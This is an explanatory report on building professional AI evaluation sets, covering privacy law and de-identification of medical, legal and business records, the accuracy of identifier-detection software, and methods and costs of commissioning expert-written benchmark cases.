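HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, stops applying to health information once a hospital has de-identified it. Hallaj and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers and exact dates. Under expert determination, the hospital can use any de-identification method if an expert certifies that the risk of re-identification is minimal. A hospital can also share a limited data set, which keeps some identifiers, if the recipient signs a data use agreement.

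Safe Harbor's list of identifiers to remove ends with "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", so someone still has to judge what is unique. Expert determination suits reconstructed cases better, because the expert can assess the finished case, including details that Safe Harbor doesn't list.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes personal data, not just health records, to have a legal basis, such as consent or a task in the public interest. Test builders face the most difficulty with pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key. Hallaj and colleagues give the traditional rule that such data remain personal.

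The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, refined that rule in September 2025 (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). The case arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. An EU agency had invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed pseudonymised comments to a third party. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, the court held that whether such data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. A legal commentary, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, calls this the "relative" approach to personal data. The ruling interprets a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that it also matters for private organisations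 because the GDPR uses the same definitions.

If a hospital sends coded notes to a test builder and keeps the key, the notes are still personal data for the hospital, but they may not be for the builder if it has no reasonable way to identify the patients. The hospital's duty to tell patients who will receive their data applies whether or not the builder can identify them. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the court assesses this duty from the hospital's side at the time of collection. Publishing the notes is harder to justify than sending them to one builder, because the patients' neighbours and colleagues could then read them.

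### How well software finds identifiers

De-identification software marks each passage that might identify someone and then deletes or replaces it. Researchers usually report recall, the share of true identifiers that the software marks, and precision, the share of marked passages that are identifiers. Software with low recall leaves in identifiers that can expose patients, while much of what low-precision software removes is clinical text that identifies no one.

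Accuracy, the share of all words handled correctly, is a poor measure of how well software removes identifiers, because most words are not identifiers. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tested software on 204 Canadian referral letters in which identifiers made up less than 5% of the text, so a program that removed nothing would have been more than 95% accurate.

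In Houston, three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in the 100 notes. Palacios and colleagues then compared eight language models with older tools, using a basic prompt that listed the 18 Safe Harbor types. These are some of the results, in percent:

| System | Kind | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Language model | 98.3 | 69.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Language model | 96.9 | 61.3 |
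| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 96.0 | 88.3 |
| OpenMed PII | Trained for de-identification | 80.1 | 69.4 |
| Stanford TiDE | Trained model plus rules | 75.9 | about 80 |
| Pattern rules alone | Rules | 57.4 | 96.4 |

DeepSeek V3.2 missed the fewest identifiers, but three in ten of its removals were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance between missed identifiers and wrong removals.

The older tools sometimes do better than language models. TiDE normally works with a list of each patient's known identifiers, which the researchers withheld so that every system had the same input. Even without the list, TiDE had a recall of 97.6% on a second set of 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, higher than any of the language models. The identifiers in those notes were mostly names, dates and numbers in standard formats, for which rules work well.

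The language models all tended to miss identifiers that people recognise only if they know the hospital. Staff know that "TCH" means Texas Children's Hospital, but a model may take it for a medical abbreviation. Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet 4.6 missed, 61 were local ones like this, mostly abbreviations for institutions and names of buildings. When the researchers added four categories of local identifier to the prompt, these misses fell to 13. But the categories came from the same notes, so the gain on new notes may be smaller. The longer prompt also made the model remove more ordinary text. With further instructions about what to keep, its recall was 96.9% and its precision 82.9%.

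The annotators had missed local identifiers too. The models removed 414 passages that the human answer key didn't list, and an expert who reviewed 49 instances confirmed that all 49 were true identifiers. The researchers then re-annotated the ten notes with the largest discrepancies, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the basic prompt, Sonnet 4.6's recall on those ten notes dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%. These were the worst ten notes, so its recall over all 100 is probably between 84.7% and the 96% in the table.

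Part of this depends on what counts as an identifier. Aghakasiri and colleagues left the names of doctors and clinics in their referral letters, so some of the Houston misses would not have counted as misses in their study. A builder should settle the definition before comparing products, because a tool's recall can depend heavily on it.

The Houston notes had about 53 identifiers each, so 500 similar notes would contain about 26,600, and even a system with 96.9% recall would miss about 825 of them. Dates made up 72% of all identifiers in the study. If the software missed every type equally often, about 595 of the 825 would be dates, but the real number is probably lower because places and local codes were harder to find. A leftover date seldom identifies anyone on its own, though a surname might. With the basic prompt, no model removed every identifier from more than 65% of the notes, so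 at least 175 of 500 notes would still contain one.

Identifiers that the software misses are a bigger problem for an archive of a million notes than for a test set of 500, because people can read all 500 after the software has finished. The readers should have a list of the hospital's buildings, clinics and abbreviations, since even trained annotators overlooked such terms. Sonnet 4.6 cost less than one cent per note, so most of the expense is paying people to read the notes.

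Software also tends to do worse on notes from a hospital other than the one that supplied its training notes. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) reports a recall of 88% on notes from Stanford, where the model was trained, and 77% on notes from a second institution. For hospital names alone, recall fell from 79% to 39%. When the researchers counted characters instead of whole identifiers, the model covered 99% of the identifying text at Stanford and 95% at the second institution. For *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested four large language models on 1,381 Stanford notes, and none found more than 66% of locations. The Stanford figures are not directly comparable with Houston's because the scoring rules differ.

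A hospital that can't send notes to a hosted model can still use a language model to remove identifiers by running it locally. Burkin combined a small local model with rules and an older trained model. On nursing notes, the most cautious setting found 98.9% of identifiers, but only about 54% of the passages it removed were identifying. A setting that removed less found 96.5% of identifiers, and 83.2% of the passages it removed were identifying. Burkin wrote the software being evaluated, but settled on the main comparisons before the final run. When the model reviewed its own findings in an earlier experiment, it wrongly discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers, so a second check by the same model can't replace a human reader.

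### Recognising a patient from what remains

A patient can be recognisable even after software has removed every listed identifier. Palacios and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 analysis of hospital data from Washington State, which included the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor but no patient names or addresses. Sweeney compared the data with news reports and uniquely matched 35 of 81 patients named in the reports.

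Test builders who favour long, detailed and unusual records are also choosing the patients who are easiest to recognise. A test case might describe a teenager with a very rare cancer who fell ill again on a school trip abroad and flew home to a particular children's hospital. Even without a name or date, her classmates would know who she is. Few people have the diagnosis, fewer of them were treated at that hospital, and only one had that sequence of events.

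Measurements and images can also be unique to a person. Hallaj and colleagues collected studies in which software matched people's retinal scans with 95% to 99% accuracy and their heart tracings with 75% to 100%. They call this "pseudo-reidentification" because it singles someone out within a dataset without revealing a name. To learn the name, an attacker would need another source that links the scan or tracing to a person. Hallaj and colleagues think outsiders are unlikely to manage this, but they expect it to become easier as technology improves and more data circulates.

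Language models make it easier to attempt to re-identify patients, since they can read a whole narrative and compare it with other text. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that used a language model as the attacker and found that notes remained vulnerable even after strong de-identification. Their own study didn't include an attack, and they note that its recall figures don't measure whether someone could infer a patient's identity from a rare diagnosis, an unusual course of treatment or distinctive phrasing. The checks of replacement identifiers in *TIDE 2.0* didn't include an attack either. High recall is therefore necessary for safe publication, but it doesn't show that records are safe to publish.

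Before publishing a case, a builder can ask someone who works on the same ward and may lawfully see the records whether they recognise the patient. If they do, the builder can change details, such as making a school trip a family holiday, replace the hospital's name with "a regional centre", or leave the case out. This is a strict test because someone on the ward knows more than most attackers would. But it reflects a real risk, since relatives and colleagues may read a published case.

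### What protection does to the case

Wrong removals can delete clinical facts. A program that mistakes "Graves" for a surname may delete it from "Graves' disease", and the model then has to answer a question about a thyroid patient without the diagnosis. To measure such damage, Aghakasiri and colleagues drew 500 wrong removals by each of three systems from each of two sets, the referral letters and 2,000 hospital discharge summaries. A computer scientist and a physician decided which removals had changed clinically relevant information.

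The share of harmful removals ranged from 3% to 89%. Multiplying that share by the number of wrong removals per document gives a rough estimate of the damage to each document.

| Text and system | Wrong removals per document | Share that changed clinical information | Clinical changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama 3.3 | 12 | 18% | 2.1 |
| Letters, Deidentify (modified) | 91 | 4% | 4.0 |
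| Letters, ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 145 | 3% | 4.1 |
| Summaries, ClinicalBERT | 8 | 53% | 4.3 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.3 | 25 | 50% | 12.6 |
| Summaries, Deidentify | 16 | 89% | 13.9 |

On the letters, Llama 3.3 had the highest share of harmful errors but did the least damage, because it made far fewer errors. A builder who compared only the shares would have chosen the wrong system. Physicians rated between 68% and 87% of the clinical changes as high-impact, depending on the system and the text. *TIDE 2.0* says this review shows that most wrong removals change a note's meaning, which is true of the discharge summaries but not of the letters.

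Even two clinical changes per letter are too many for a test case if one of them affects the fact the answer depends on. The builder should compare the finished case with the original and restore anything the software removed by mistake. This has to happen before the case leaves the hospital, because it requires someone with permission to see the original.

Removing dates from a record hides the time between events. A rash that begins eight days after the first dose of an antibiotic suggests a drug reaction, but a rash with no known start date could have many causes. Posada and colleagues solve this in *TIDE 2.0* by moving all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, so every interval stays the same. The notes in *SHIELD* use shifts of 3 to 90 days. A 90-day shift can still move a case of influenza from January to April, so builders should check any case where the season matters.

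Placeholders cause a different problem, because a note full of blanks or tags such as "[NAME]" looks like research data, which could reveal to a model that it is being tested. Blanks can also make it unclear whether a note refers to the patient's daughter or the patient's surgeon. Realistic substitutes avoid both problems. They also protect patients, because a real name that the software has missed is harder to spot among invented ones. The substitutes need to be consistent. If Dr Doe becomes Dr Polk in one note and Dr Reyes in the next, the model may treat them as two different doctors.

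*PhysicianBench* shows how much a builder can alter real records and still have physicians accept the result. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) based its 100 tasks on consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each task includes a patient's record in a working copy of a hospital record system, where the model has to look up results, place orders and write notes. The records came from an already de-identified Stanford database. Liu and colleagues then shifted dates, changed demographic details and adjusted clinical values while trying to preserve their medical meaning. They released the benchmark openly.

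A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. For each task, an expert worked through a checklist, a language model proposed edits based on the expert's comments, and physicians approved or rejected each edit. They repeated this until they had approved everything. This care is reasonable because small changes can alter the right answer. For example, some tasks ask for the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which doctors use to decide whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs a blood thinner. Making such a patient two years older adds a point to the score if the age goes from 64 to 66, but not from 67 to 69.

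The checklist covered the clarity of the instructions, clinical accuracy, the scoring criteria and consistency with the record. It had no item on whether anyone could recognise the patient, so the physicians' approval is evidence of medical quality but not of privacy. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, but that score can't show whether the alterations made them easier or harder. A hospital could find out by running the same model on the original records under a contract that allows it.

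### Court records, client files and trade secrets

Outside medicine, builders have less research on de-identification to rely on, and the main problem is often getting permission to use records. Court records are open to anyone but contain a great deal about people's lives. Rule 5.2 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires filers to shorten Social Security and account numbers to the last four digits, birth dates to the year and children's names to initials, but it allows adults' names to stay in. The parties and their lawyers are responsible for these redactions, so a builder can't assume that a court has checked them.

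Republishing a court record can also increase the harm. To read about a stranger's bankruptcy, someone now has to know that it happened and look up the file. If the file is in a dataset that thousands of people download, they may come across it without looking for it. In the EU, personal data remain personal even after a court has published them. Replacing the names takes little work and seldom affects the legal question, although readers will still recognize a famous case from its facts.

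A lawyer's own files are much harder to use. The duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, even if it is neither secret nor embarrassing. Legal privilege, which is narrower, lets the client withhold confidential communications about legal advice from the other side, but showing them to an outsider can destroy that protection. Both exist for the client's benefit, so a firm generally needs the client's informed consent to contribute files to a test. Deleting the client's name does not remove the need for consent, particularly if the opposing party would recognise the dispute.

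Business records may contain trade secrets, which are legally protected only while they stay secret. Safe Harbor lists 18 types of identifiers to remove, but no such list exists for trade secrets. The secret may be a supplier's discount, a formula in a spreadsheet or the whole method the document describes, and only someone who knows the business can tell. Removing it can also ruin the case. If a builder changes the prices in a sales forecast, the totals, the charts and the manager's comments about them have to change as well, or the case will contain contradictions that weren't in the original record.

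Workplace documents also contain information about the people who wrote them. According to Clifford Chance, the EU court held in the Banco Popular case that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. By the same reasoning, a manager's memo criticising a project can be personal data about the manager, even if it mentions no client or customer.

### Contractors who upload their past work

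In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* that WIRED had reviewed internal documents and that the purpose was to test how well AI systems perform real tasks. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, the companies wanted the actual files, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code, and the original request from a manager or colleague. They preferred complex work that had taken a long time.

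OpenAI's contractors had to remove personal and proprietary information themselves, using a tool OpenAI gave them called "Superstar Scrubbing". Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data* reports that legal experts saw a significant intellectual property risk in relying on contractors to identify confidential material.

The experts' concern is reasonable. A former employee often has no right to keep the file, let alone pass it on, and removing the company's name doesn't change that. The employee also may not know which parts are secret. In Houston, trained annotators who could consult a doctor and regulatory staff still overlooked identifiers. A contractor working alone with a scrubbing tool has less help and a harder task. Searching for names and account numbers won't reveal that a particular profit margin is confidential.

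The files would be valuable for testing because a real request paired with the finished work is hard to invent. Asking the employer for them is safer, because the employer can check the files and consult its clients before releasing anything. Builders should also state whether they will use the files for training, testing or both. Outlook Business mentions both purposes, and a model can't be fairly tested on a file it has trained on. Permission matters for any test whose tasks come from practitioners' work, including GDPval.

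### What authored cases avoid

When an expert writes a case from general knowledge, no hospital or company has to release a file and no data use agreement applies. If the expert agrees, the builder can send the case to any provider and publish it. The builder also doesn't have to remove identifiers or repair the damage that removal causes. For a small team without a hospital or law firm as a partner, these advantages may be reason enough to choose newly written cases.

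But experts may base newly written cases on real people they have worked with. A paediatrician who needs a difficult case may describe a patient from last winter, changing her name but keeping the same rare disease, family and sequence of events. This case carries the same privacy risk as one derived from a record, and the usual checks miss it because reviewers have no original to compare it with and haven't been told that the patient is real. The same applies to a lawyer who describes a former client's divorce, since the duty of confidentiality covers what the lawyer remembers as well as what is in the file.

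Builders can reduce this risk by asking each author whether a particular person or matter inspired the case. If so, the author should change circumstances that don't affect the professional problem, or combine features of several matters, until neither the client nor a close colleague would recognise the case. A second practitioner from the same field and region can check whether it is still recognisable. As with the German composite vignettes, though, a merged case may combine features that seldom occur together.

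## Commissioning new cases from experts

A file from a clinic or a law firm already has irrelevant details, gaps and a problem that somebody really had. An expert who writes a case from nothing has to invent all of these, and it is easier to invent a tidy patient with an interesting disease. A builder can prevent much of this by commissioning the cases in eight steps:

1. Write a blueprint, a table of the situations the test has to cover and the number of cases for each.
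2. Recruit practitioners who do this work now.
3. Brief each author on one situation at a time, without showing them any model's answers or the prompts behind any synthetic training data.
4. Collect the drafts, with the author's answer on a separate page.
5. Have a second expert answer each case without seeing the author's answer.
6. Where the two answers differ, revise the case, the answer or both.
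7. Pilot the set on practitioners and on models that will not take part in the comparison.
8. Freeze the set by fixing the wording, dating it and storing a copy that nobody edits.

Step 3 matters most when the cases are used to check whether a model has picked up its generator's habits. An author who has read the generator's prompts may reproduce its situations and phrasing, and a model with those habits would then score well on a test meant to detect them.

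### The blueprint and the authors

The proportions in a blueprint should come from counts of real work, such as a clinic's appointment log or a law firm's list of new matters. An organisation that won't release any records may still release totals, because a figure such as "12% of calls concern back pain" doesn't identify anyone.

Some builders use exam outlines instead. For *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), researchers chose the conditions for 100 vignettes by matching the outline of an American specialist exam with a standard course and a handbook, and prioritized cases with broad educational value. This suits a test of knowledge because an exam outline lists what an eye doctor should know, but the outline may give a rare disease as much space as a common one.

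Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used economic statistics to design *GDPval*. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each, selected the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings, for 44 occupations in all. Experts then matched their tasks to an official list of what people in each occupation do. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, so the average score over all tasks does not weight occupations by how many people work in them.

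The GDPval experts had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. But an experienced law partner may not have drafted a lease in ten years, and the job may have changed since then, so builders should also ask when each author last did the task.

Each category should have several authors, so that one person's specialty, country and phrasing don't dominate it. A single Australian family doctor wrote all 142 items of *AusClinBench* (2026). The harm is limited because the benchmark tests knowledge of published Australian rules, and the author recorded each rule's source, supporting sentence and effective date. In a test of judgment, one doctor's habits would determine which answers count as right. Five authors in four countries wrote the ophthalmology vignettes, but they sometimes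 worked outside their own subspecialty with reference books open, so those cases are likely to resemble the books.

### A brief for one case

To keep authors from working backwards from a diagnosis, a brief can start from the request for help. This invented example is for a test of advice to family doctors:

> In case 23 of 120, a care home nurse messages your practice about an older resident who has been more confused since yesterday, and the practice must decide today what to do. Write the message as a busy nurse would, in no more than 80 words. Then write the parts of the resident's file that you would normally have open, which are the medication list and the last two notes. Include what such a file usually contains, even if irrelevant to the problem, but leave out anything the nurse would probably not have checked. Choose an everyday cause, or leave the cause unsettled if you would not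 know it at this stage. The question will be "What should the practice do now?" On a separate page, list what a competent doctor must do, what they might reasonably do, and what would be harmful. If good colleagues would disagree, explain how. Name any guideline you relied on and the country it applies to. Do not describe a real resident. If one inspired the case, tell us so that we can change the details with you. Please write without a chatbot, and note how long the case took.

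Briefs in the same category should call for different answers. If every confused resident is an emergency, a model can score well by recognising the word "confused". Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *FinEvo-Bench*, a set of 120 tasks from real financial cases, by having experts pick six cases that differed in substance for each kind of work. The six on financial statements range from a healthy manufacturer to a trader in financial distress.

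### Blind answers, pilots and a frozen copy

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), the largest public set for law and finance, shows why the second expert should answer blind. The team, at the data company Scale AI, recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 weighted scoring criteria. The team asked for questions that the professionals, their colleagues or their clients would care about, and discouraged anything that resembled an exam. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and finally an independent expert marked each criterion as valid or not. The experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria.

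This figure measures only how often experts accept a criterion they are shown. Agreement was much lower when two experts applied the criteria to the same model answers on 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa was 0.589, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a second expert answers the case before seeing the rubric and recommends something the rubric penalises, the builder learns of the problem before scoring any model.

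When two experts disagree about a case, it may lack a fact that its author took for granted, or the reference answer may be too narrow and need an alternative. If they still disagree after discussing the case, the builder can accept both answers or drop the case, but dropping every such case would remove the hard judgments from the test.

In a pilot, a few practitioners take the test under the same conditions as the models. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) did something similar for *Synthetic Hospital*, a set of 1,268 invented patient records. On a scale from 0 to 1, seven physicians averaged 0.05 for summarising a patient's chart, while the best model scored 0.55. Practising doctors are unlikely to be that much worse than a model at a routine part of their job, so the scoring probably rewards long lists of findings, which a doctor leaves out of a short summary. A builder who sees such a result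 in a pilot should fix the scoring before comparing models with people.

Statistics from a pilot can also help identify faulty cases. For each of the 45 patient posts from the earlier symptom-checker study, Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, calculated the share of test takers who solved the case and the correlation between solving it and solving the others of the same urgency. They removed cases that nobody solved and cases with a negative correlation, then trimmed the rest while keeping the mix of complaints. This left 27 cases for laypeople and 27 for symptom checkers. Scores on these shorter sets closely followed scores on all 45, though some of that match is automatic because the full set includes the same cases.

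The method failed for language models because the study had only five of them. Nine cases went unsolved, and only six had a positive correlation. With so few models, a builder should use these figures to decide which cases to reread. A negative correlation may mean that the reference answer is wrong. A case that no model solves may be the most useful one in a test for dangerous failures, and removing it would hide the models' weakness.

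After the pilot, the builder should store the final files with a version number, a date and a hash, which is a short code computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) compared their company's medical assistant with GPT-5 on 254 cases written by physicians, and their product did better. They describe the set as frozen but did not keep the freeze date, version identifier or hash, so an outsider can't verify that the archived cases are the ones the two systems answered.

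### Too much explanation and too little clutter

Experts who write a case know what the problem is, so they tend to explain it in the request. According to *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), requests in GDPval's public set of 220 tasks average 337 words, and 43% of the tasks have no file attached. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people at work often have to find out what the task is. When they removed context from the prompts, performance fell, so some of the original performance reflected context that a manager's two-line email would not have included.

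GDPval tasks start from actual work products, so they are closer to reconstructed cases than to purely invented ones. But Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. These exclusions made the tasks practical to share and run, and also removed much of what makes office work hard to hand over to someone new.

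Finley and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, had professionals build 130 healthcare and finance tasks with short requests and many files. Healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, while finance requests average 81 words and come with about 26. In one task, an urgent-care clinician wants someone to look at the blood results before a patient with "textbook Bell's palsy", a usually temporary facial paralysis, goes home. The chart includes neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery and a stroke. The task has nine files, seven of them administrative forms.

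Experts can therefore write clutter and false premises when a builder asks for them, but they may overuse them. Most requests at work don't hide a serious problem such as a stroke, and a model that distrusted every premise could do well on a set where many do. So rubrics also need to penalise false alarms. In the finance task about a new client's fund, the model has to find a price entered in the wrong currency unit, which overstates a holding by about $25.7 million, without challenging another price that looks odd but is correct.

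The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and the typical healthcare task has about 48. A model that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 23% of such tasks. When Finley and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, the same model passed 62.4% in healthcare. The low pass rates are therefore compatible with mostly correct work, although a single missed criterion may be as serious as a missed stroke.

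Cases with a clearly stated problem also tend to have simpler answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) includes 852 standardised scenarios that state the question and supply the facts needed to answer it. Another 365 cases are real laboratory reports with little context and no stated problem. The scenarios average 3.6 scoring criteria per case, and the laboratory reports average 8.2. This is partly because the model has to work out what is wrong in a laboratory report before it can recommend anything.

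### Phrases that reveal the answer

The best-known study of authors' verbal habits used short sentences that online workers wrote for a dataset called SNLI. Each worker read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program to identify which of the three types a new sentence was from that sentence alone. The program was right about 67% of the time, while always choosing the most common type would have been right 34% of the time.

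The workers had taken shortcuts. They often added "not" to make a sentence false. To make it merely possible, they added a purpose, such as selling something to support a family, and to keep it true, they removed details such as a person's sex. Other researchers found the same weakness in six of ten similar datasets, where programs that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common answer, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

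Doctors and lawyers write longer texts with more care, so these percentages don't apply to professional cases. Published measurements of such phrases in sets written by professionals are hard to find, so the size of the problem there is unknown. It could still occur, because an expert who writes twenty cases, each with a known answer, is likely to repeat phrases.

Suppose the correct answer is self-care in 20 cases and seeing a doctor in 40. The writers used the phrase "otherwise well" in 18 of the self-care cases and two of the doctor cases. A program that looked only for this phrase would classify 56 of the 60 correctly. A builder can find such phrases by counting common words separately for each answer, or by training a simple classifier on part of the case, as Gururangan and colleagues did. Having several people write the cases in each category makes the problem less likely, and an editor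 can add "otherwise well" to some of the doctor cases if it would be true of those patients.

### OpenAI's two HealthBench sets

In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI describes the conversations in both of its medical benchmarks as realistic, but they have different origins. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that the 5,000 conversations in the original HealthBench of 2025 are simulations. OpenAI produced them through synthetic generation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail. Much of the professional judgment in the set is in the scoring criteria, which physicians wrote.

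For HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, physicians wrote the conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) say these are real tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. They selected 525 of 15,079 candidate conversations, and three or more physicians wrote and settled the rubric for each.

The conversations differ from ordinary use, although the subtitle calls them "real clinician chats". In about a third, physicians were deliberately looking for weaknesses, which busy doctors don't have time to do. Hicks and colleagues also selected for quality, so muddled and trivial questions are probably scarce. They made conversations that were difficult for recent OpenAI models about 3.5 times as common as in the candidate pool.

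This change in case mix can shift a score considerably. If a model scores 40 on difficult conversations and 80 on the rest, raising the difficult share from 20% to 70% lowers its average from 72 to 52. Reweighting would restore the 72, but that figure would only estimate the model's average on the pool, and there is no evidence that the pool is a random sample of clinicians' conversations.

The selection fits OpenAI's stated aim of leaving room to measure progress, but it complicates comparisons with people. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Choosing cases on which OpenAI's models did badly should have lowered the models' scores, so it doesn't explain their lead, but the rubrics might.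 OpenAI uses feedback from its network of physicians both to shape ChatGPT's health answers and to develop evaluation criteria. A model that has learned what those physicians prefer may have an advantage over a good doctor who writes a brief reply.

### Checking whether cases look real

One way to check authored cases is to mix them with real ones and ask practitioners which is which. Park and colleagues gave ten physicians five real hospital charts and five from Synthetic Hospital. The physicians were right in 53 of 100 judgments (margin of error 43% to 63%). This is consistent with guessing, but the test used only ten charts.

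Park and colleagues had also converted the real charts to the layout of the synthetic ones, so that formatting wouldn't give them away, and removed sections that only one kind could have. The real charts lost their assessment and plan, where doctors set out their reasoning. This made the comparison fairer but took away material that might have helped the physicians tell real charts from synthetic ones.

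The physicians judged one chart at a time, so even a perfect result would not show that the set has the right mix of cases. Even a set of genuine charts can have the wrong mix. Synthetic Hospital takes its patients from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and Park and colleagues state that its mix is not meant to match a population. They add that Synthetic Hospital does not simulate missing data, contradictions or documentation errors.

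Experts also can't reliably tell who wrote a case. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 clinicians read vignettes about post-traumatic stress disorder, all written by language models. They attributed 77.8% of the vignettes to AI when the model had worked from a bare prompt, but only 14.7% when it had a detailed account of the patient's thinking. The researchers paid £7.50 an hour, far less than clinicians usually earn, which may have affected who took part and how closely they read.

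To check the mix, a builder has to compare totals for the set with totals for the real population. Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026) did this at Oracle in *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, using artificial records that test software for finding overdue care. Each row concerns one patient and one recommended check, such as a blood test. The set had serious defects but passed the team's existing quality checks, which measured whether the software still produced useful output. The team then revised the set and compared both versions with totals from an operational system, all expressed as percentages.

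| Measure | Original set | Revised set | Operational records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 79.4 | 72.2 | 67.0 |
| Rows with enough information to use | 12.8 | 20.1 | 29.9 |
| Patients with no usable row | 38.9 | 3.1 | 30.5 |
| Descriptions that begin with one of the three commonest opening words | 100.0 | 55.6 | 100.0 |

The revision brought the first two figures closer to the operational records and moved the other two much further away. Almost a third of the patients in those records had no usable row, and the revision nearly eliminated such patients. The real descriptions are as repetitive as those in the original set, though the varied ones may read better. Bazgir and colleagues count these changes as improvements in "internal realism" and treat closeness to the source as a separate aim. By their measure, the average distance from the operational records rose from 9.7 to 30.7.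 Closeness to the source matters more than internal realism for a test that should estimate performance in use.

They also found that the artificial records were too complete. The patient's race was unknown in 65% of the operational records and language in 64%, while the artificial records had far fewer blanks. Experts writing individual cases make the same mistake when they give every patient a known age, a complete medication list and a clear account of when the symptoms began. A builder with 100 written cases can count such details in a spreadsheet and compare the counts with totals from the service where the model will be used.

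### Experts as editors of model drafts

Some builders try to save time by having a language model write the drafts. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* for 50 dilemmas in which two medically reasonable recommendations favour different values, such as a patient's wishes and a patient's safety. The model started from published clinical cases and revised its drafts in response to automated feedback. When the researchers made that feedback compulsory, the model over-corrected and removed the clinical detail that made a case specific.

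One physician then approved, edited or rejected each draft, and a second approved or rejected it without knowing the first one's view. Sixty of the 110 drafts failed. Physicians edited 24 of the remaining 50 and changed a median of 42% of the words in the vignettes they edited. At most 26 of the 110 drafts (24%) passed as the model had written them.

Dilemmas are harder to write than routine cases, so the rejection rate may be lower elsewhere. The review did produce cases without one clear answer. When 25 physicians took the test, neither option got more than 70% of the votes in 24 of the 50 cases. But an edited draft keeps the generating model's choice of situation and much of its wording, so it is unsuitable for checking whether another model has learned that generator's patterns, however carefully a physician has corrected the medicine.

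### What the experts' time costs

Builders report effort in different units, so the two sources are hard to compare directly. Deng and colleagues give the clearest total for cases from records. It took about 1,200 person-hours, or ten hours per task, to select and de-identify the financial cases, assemble the files, write answers and rubrics, and cross-check everything. Six tasks share each rubric, so a set with a separate rubric for every task could take longer.

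For each legal question in *LexRubric* (2026), three experts worked in turn on the reference answer and rubric. Each expert earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question, for a total of $132 to $221, not including any cost of finding or writing the question.

| Set | Source of cases | Reported work | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Real financial cases | 1,200 hours for 120 tasks | 10 hours |
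| *LexRubric* | Legal questions | Three paid experts per question | $132–$221 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Questions by practitioners | 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks | 18 criteria |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Practitioners' own work | At least three expert reviews per task | 5 reviews |
| Chandak and colleagues | Model drafts | 110 drafts reviewed for 50 cases | 2.2 drafts |

Records can save expert time when they already contain a professional's answer. The clinicians who reviewed PhysicianBench for Liu and colleagues checked that each task was faithful to the specialist's original answer instead of writing a new one. The saving is smaller if the builder doubts the recorded answer. The NOHARM cases needed about 127 expert ratings each, even though each case began with a specialist's reply.

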